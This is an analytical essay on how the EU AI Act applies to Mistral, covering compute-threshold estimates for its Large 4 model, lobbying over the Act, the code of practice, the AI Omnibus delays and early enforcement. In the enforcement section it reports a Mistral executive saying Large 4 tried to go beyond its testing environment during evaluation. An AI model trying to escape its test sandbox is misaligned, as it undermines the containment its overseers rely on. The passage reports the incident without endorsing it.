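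Mistral changed too. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion, about 29 times its first funding round, at a valuation of over €21 billion, according to The Straits Times' *France’s Mistral unveils ‘Le Chonk’, its latest model in sovereign AI push*. South Korea's Samsung led the round, and another investor is the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that produce advanced chips. The French defence ministry had signed an agreement with Mistral that January, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. The French government, whose ministers had defended Mistral in 2023 in the hope that it would grow, was now also its customer. Mistral was still small next to its American rivals. Anthropic was reportedly preparing a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, roughly 80 times Mistral's valuation.

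### How the law came to bind Mistral

The basic duties have applied to Mistral since 2 August 2025, regardless of how much computing power it uses. CNA's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* then named it among the affected developers, along with Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. When Mistral AI released Large 3 that December, its launch page, *mistral 3*, directed customers to its AI Governance Hub for technical documentation of the kind the Act requires.

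It is less clear when Mistral entered the systemic-risk tier. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark guessed in 2024 that the company had already passed 10^25 FLOP with its Mistral Large model. He assumed that developers use 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip in practice and pay $2 an hour for each chip, which put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million, or $10 million with an allowance for failed runs. He thought many companies, including Mistral, had spent more than that on a single training run, and predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

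Clark called the Mistral figure a guess, and he works for a competitor. His cost estimate is also too low, because he used the chip's speed at 8-bit precision, which is faster but less exact. At the more common 16-bit precision, the chip is half as fast, so the cost would have been about $20 million. Mistral could have afforded that too, but this shows only that it could have passed the threshold.

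Mistral AI said it trained Large 3 on 3,000 H200 chips but did not say for how long. Running at 35% of their peak 16-bit speed, those chips would need about 110 days to reach the threshold.

Mistral disclosed more about Large 4, which it previewed on 6 October 2026. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reports that the company trained the model from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, and The Straits Times gives the time as two months. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. The following total is an original estimate, not a figure from Mistral or the Commission. It assumes that Mistral used 35% of the chips' peak speed over 60 days of 86,400 seconds each:

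3,800 × (60 × 86,400) × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.35 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is 1.7 times the threshold. The table shows how it changes when one or two of the inputs do.

| Change in the inputs | Estimate (× 10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7 |
| 4,000 chips, as in The Straits Times and Journal du Net | 1.8 |
| 45 days of training instead of 60 | 1.3 |
| 25% of peak speed instead of 35% | 1.2 |
| 20% of peak speed | 1.0 |
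| 8-bit precision, with 25% of a doubled peak speed | 2.5 |
| Three more weeks of training on all the chips | 2.3 |

The least certain input is the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Chips spend much of that time generating text, which uses them less efficiently than ordinary training does. If they averaged less than about 20% of peak speed, Large 4 would fall just short of the threshold. But the Act also counts reinforcement learning, and Mistral continued it for three weeks after the preview, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

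A second method, the usual formula of six times the active parameters times the number of training tokens, gives a less certain answer. Large 4 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 52 billion of them for each token, so it would reach 10^25 FLOP after 32 trillion tokens. Some developers of open models have reported training on about 15 trillion tokens and others on more than 30 trillion, so Large 4 may have needed the reinforcement learning to pass the threshold. It probably belongs in the systemic-risk tier, but not by a wide margin.

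news.at's *Mistral Large 4* notes that Mistral's documents do not include the model's classification under the AI Act. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, but can argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk.

Even below the threshold, Large 4 would probably not qualify for the open-source exemption, which the Act reserves for models under free and open-source licences. Anyone can download and adapt Large 4, but according to news.at, companies need a separate commercial licence to offer it to others as a service. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act, but Large 4 came out later, so Mistral's duties for it applied from the day of release.

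### Whether to raise the threshold

Raising the threshold would be the easiest way for the EU to help Mistral. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which Parliament and the Council can block but do not have to approve. The law also requires the Commission to update the threshold when technology changes, so it could justify an increase without mentioning any company.

The debate began in early 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong model that it said it had trained cheaply. In Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that many models had probably passed 10^25 FLOP, which favoured a higher threshold. But he also said DeepSeek had shown that a developer could reach the frontier with less computing power, so a higher threshold might miss dangerous models. Regnier said the threshold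 "should be adjusted over time" and supplemented with tests of what models can do. Pinsent Masons thought an increase would fit the Commission's wider effort to cut regulation.

By April 2026, experts and some EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models could exceed it within months. Clark's prediction that the tier would grow was turning out to be right. Mistral AI, in a policy paper it called a playbook for European AI, asked the EU to "define systemic-risk thresholds" for general-purpose models but did not name a figure.

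The threshold was still 10^25 in late 2026. This counts against the simplest prediction of the home-jurisdiction hypothesis, because the Commission had the power to raise the threshold and a respectable technical reason to do so, and a European company would have gained. But an increase would also have helped many foreign companies. By Epoch AI's count in May 2026, a threshold of 10^26 would have exempted about fifteen models from the stricter duties and left three subject to them. Officials who cared about Mistral might still have refused to exempt so many other developers, particularly after Anthropic's Mythos had shown what a frontier model could do to computer security.

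If the estimate above is right, a smaller increase in the threshold, to 3 × 10^25, would have excluded Large 4 but still covered the models that took the most computing power to train. Proposing such a threshold would be much stronger evidence of favouritism than the original choice of 10^25, which was made when no European model was close to it.

### Draghi, Washington and the company heads

Fears for competitiveness had already reached the centre of EU politics in September 2024, a few weeks after the AI Act entered into force. At the Commission's request, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote a report on why the EU economy was falling behind. He cited the Act's additional requirements for general-purpose models, which apply to frontier developers, as an example of precautionary rules that hold back innovation.

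The AI liability directive was the first proposal to be dropped. The Commission had proposed it in 2022 to help people sue over harm caused by AI systems, partly by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal removed no existing duty, and a separate directive adopted in 2024 had already extended liability for defective products to software. The proposal would have applied to users of AI as well as developers, so its withdrawal is only weak evidence about how the EU treats frontier developers.

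The announcement came on the same day that US Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that Europe's rules were holding the technology back. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, denied that American pressure was the reason and said that the EU wanted to be more competitive. The timing gives some reason to doubt her denial, but the announcement was part of the Commission's annual work programme, which it prepares well in advance. In April the US mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice for general-purpose models, complaining about the duties that fell on American developers. The US government was therefore defending its own developers abroad, as the hypothesis would predict.

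European business made its broadest request on 3 July 2025, when the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. The pause would have covered the high-risk rules, which apply to AI in areas such as recruitment and medical devices, and the duties on general-purpose models, which were due to start a month later. The Commission refused the next day, so Mistral, a European developer, got no relief from the frontier duties despite the support of much larger European companies.

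In September 2025, Draghi said that the code and the Commission's guidelines had clarified the rules for general-purpose models, and he asked for a pause only in the high-risk rules. The Commission's eventual proposal made the same distinction.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, continued to argue against the reasoning behind strict rules. After the heads of American AI companies warned in September 2026 that AI could threaten humanity's existence, he dismissed such arguments as self-serving, according to CNA's *France's Mistral launches AI model it says outperforms some Chinese rivals*. An American company could gain from rules that a smaller rival finds hard to afford. But Mensch also had an interest in dismissing the warnings, because Mistral sells models that customers can download and run without supervision, and fewer officials would accept that if they believed the warnings.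 His objection also doesn't address much of the systemic-risk tier, which covers cyberattacks and manipulation as well as the loss of human control.

The playbook is a better guide to what Mistral wanted from EU law. Its first five measures concern visas, doctoral funding and other ways to attract researchers, and regulation comes sixth. It calls for simpler rules "without sacrificing underlying regulatory goals", a single portal for reporting incidents, and no new duties until the standards and guidance for them exist. It does not propose abolishing the systemic-risk tier. These requests are milder than those Mistral's supporters made in 2023, perhaps because the company was larger and already had staff working on compliance.

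### Who signed the code of practice

A week after the letter from the company heads, the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts had drafted. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to developers in the systemic-risk tier. The code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance, as Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* explains. Developers that do not sign must show compliance another way.

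Mistral was among the first companies to say it would sign the code, days after Mensch had signed the request for a pause. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also signed. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The European developer made the same choice as most of the American ones, so the companies did not divide by home jurisdiction.

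Mistral could consistently sign the code and ask for a pause, because the letter was an attempt to change the law and the code was the cheapest way to comply if that attempt failed. Mistral also had a commercial reason to sign. It presents itself as the safer European alternative to American companies and sells to banks, manufacturers and governments that want their data to stay under EU law. Such customers may prefer a supplier that follows the EU's own code, so the AI Act had become partly a selling point for Mistral. This conflicts with the hypothesis's assumption that local developers want weaker rules at home, since one may gain from a strict rule that its customers value.

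The signature's effect on Mistral is hard to judge. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, ranked nine developers on how they manage risk. Mistral came last, behind xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, according to La Gazette France's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. Mistral answered that it complied with the AI Act and that the ranking penalised developers of downloadable models. The second point is weak, because all three Chinese companies also publish such models and ranked higher. But the raters relied on public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, which Mistral had not returned, so its low score may partly reflect missing information.

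### What the Omnibus delayed

The Commission gave way on the high-risk rules in November 2025, when it proposed amendments known as the AI Omnibus, which became law in July 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that the rules for high-risk AI systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, 16 and 12 months earlier.

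The Omnibus also made the law stricter in one respect, by adding a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban followed a scandal over such images, generated by xAI's Grok, on Musk's social network X. xAI is American, but a legislature with xAI in its own territory could hardly have defended the practice either.

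The Omnibus seems to have left the main duties on general-purpose models unchanged. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (October 2026) lists duties, taken from the Commission's guidance, that match the ones the EU adopted in 2024. The maximum fine is also the same. However, the amended law gives officials more power over companies that build products on their own models, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Mistral with its assistant. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, can inspect these companies' premises and interview people there.

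The table sets the main requests against what had happened by late 2026.

| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the high-risk duties | Company heads, Draghi | Delay of 12 to 16 months |
| Pause the duties on general-purpose models | Company heads, including Mensch | No pause; duties applied from August 2025 |
| Update the computing threshold | Experts and some EU governments | Still 10^25 FLOP |
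| Change course on the code of practice | US government | Code published; most leading American developers signed |
| No new duties before standards exist | Mistral, among others | Largely met for high-risk systems by the delay |

American pressure explains this pattern poorly. US objections focused on large American developers and platforms, so if the EU had been yielding to that pressure, the obvious first step would have been to loosen the duties on frontier models. Instead, the EU loosened rules that mattered more to European hospitals, banks and factories.

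### Home industry or missing standards?

The delay could be intended to help European industry. The EU has few frontier developers, but it has thousands of companies that make machinery and medical devices or use AI to choose staff and assess loans. Those companies would have paid much of the cost of the high-risk rules, while foreign developers pay most of the cost of the duties on general-purpose models. A government that wanted to protect local employers would delay the high-risk rules but not the general-purpose duties, as the EU did.

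The Commission gave another explanation, that companies could not comply because technical standards were not ready. The Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and human oversight, in general terms. European standards bodies were supposed to turn these into detailed specifications by 2025 but missed the deadline. Without the specifications, a company could not know how to test its product, and smaller companies would have had the most trouble working it out. Developers of general-purpose models had the code of practice, which was also late but came out three weeks before their duties applied.

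Both explanations predict a delay for high-risk systems and none for frontier developers, so the details of the negotiation matter more. The Commission first proposed that the high-risk duties start some months after it confirmed that standards were available, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as final limits. That link makes sense only if the availability of standards was a genuine concern. Parliament and the Council kept the dates but dropped the link because they wanted companies to know exactly when the duties would start. As a result, the rules will start to apply in December 2027 even if the standards are still missing.

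The length of the delays also fits the official reason slightly better. The EU delayed the rules for AI in recruitment or lending by 16 months, and those for AI in machinery and other regulated products, where European manufacturers have the most at stake, by 12. But the rules for regulated products were already due to start later, and they still will.

A dispute over machinery and medical devices nearly defeated the package. The first attempt at a final deal failed in April 2026 because the centre-right in Parliament, backed by Germany, wanted these products to follow their own sectors' laws instead of the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. A temporary shortage of standards cannot explain a demand for a lasting change. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the EU rules a "corset" on industrial AI. Germany is the EU's largest maker of machinery,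 and it played a similar role in 2013 over carbon dioxide emissions from cars.

Merz's opponents also appealed to the interests of European companies. The Social Democrats, his coalition partners, wrote to their colleagues in the European Parliament the day before the talks, warning that the changes would create gaps in protection and help foreign companies more than European ones. Several member states also opposed the exemption. Because both sides appealed to local industry, a home-industry explanation needs a reason why one view of that industry's interests won.

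The two explanations also overlap, because employees of companies and consultancies hold many of the seats on the committees that write European standards. Companies could use those seats to slow the work, though nobody has shown that they did so on purpose. Missing standards best explain why the EU delayed the high-risk rules when it did, and manufacturers' interests why Germany wanted to go further.

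Mistral's growth did not win frontier developers a similar delay. During the negotiation over the Act itself, Mistral was a start-up with a few dozen employees, yet it helped persuade the EU's three largest governments to fight the duties on general-purpose models. By the Omnibus negotiation it was worth over €10 billion, but the German government used its influence on machinery instead. A likely reason is that the duties had turned out to be bearable. In 2023, when they were still a draft, Mistral's adviser claimed they might ruin a young company. By 2026 Mistral had signed the code, kept growing and raised money with the duties in force, so ministers had less reason to protect it from them.

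If the EU uses strict rules to slow foreign rivals, those rules should lose their purpose once local firms catch up, and Mistral had not yet done so. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored the preview of Large 4 at 38 on its general index, the highest for any model from outside the United States and China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. At least five open Chinese models scored higher, up to 46. Mistral's scientists told Journal du Net that they had used a third to half as many chips as most Chinese laboratories, while the largest developers had hundreds of thousands. An EU trying to slow its rivals would therefore still have had reason to keep the duties in 2026.

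### Enforcement and the release of Large 4

On 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on general-purpose models began to apply, the Commission gained the power to enforce them. It first used that power on 29 August, when the AI Office sent two sets of formal information requests. According to Mondaq, one set covered security, independent outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that developers of some of the world's most advanced models had received these requests. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

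Arab48 instead links the 30 companies to questions about safety, but Mondaq's account is more detailed. Arab48 also says the recipients included Chinese companies. The Commission has not named any recipients, so it is unclear whether Mistral was one. A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks the same fine as it would for other breaches.

The AI Office chose the larger group of companies based on what they had failed to do, a test that is neutral on its face. Mistral's position under that test is unclear. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, a page about Large 3, lists the properties of the model's training data as "Undisclosed", but a developer can publish the required summary elsewhere. Mistral's signature on the code does not show whether it published the summary, which is a separate duty that the code does not cover. As of 11 October, the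 Commission was still reviewing the answers, and a request does not mean that it has found a breach.

Large 4 gave the AI Office a more difficult case. Mistral advertised the model's skill at finding and repairing security flaws and, according to news.at, acknowledged that it could make real attacks easier. On one test of finding, reproducing and patching such flaws, the preview scored 82%, while the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 0% and 1%. Those two models had declined some of the tasks, so the gap reflects their safeguards more than their ability. On Artificial Analysis's wider index of cyber skills, Large 4 scored 50 and the best models 56. Mistral's vice-president of science, Pierre Stock, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment and that the company had expected and prevented this.

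As a precaution, Mistral blocked malicious requests during the preview and gave cybersecurity companies and state authorities early access. It says that in its own tests, the model refused 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks. On 29 October it released the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Stock said in CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* that once a model is out, "it's impossible to contain access".

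The AI Act does not forbid such a release, but it requires developers in the systemic-risk tier to assess and reduce the risks. News.at mentions no objection from the Commission, but reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing open and closed models to understand what they could do. In the spring, by contrast, a European Parliament committee had invited Anthropic to a hearing on Mythos. Either the company's nationality or the strength of its model could explain the extra attention.

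The AI Office can restrict a model's availability in the EU in serious cases, but this would do little about copies already on other people's computers. Stock described that to Journal du Net as an advantage for customers, since nobody could cut off their access. If the Commission takes no action over Large 4, it may be satisfied with Mistral's precautions, unwilling to act against the EU's leading developer, or aware that an order would come too late. It will be easier to judge whether the Commission treats developers equally once it has decided cases in which Mistral and an American developer committed the same breach.
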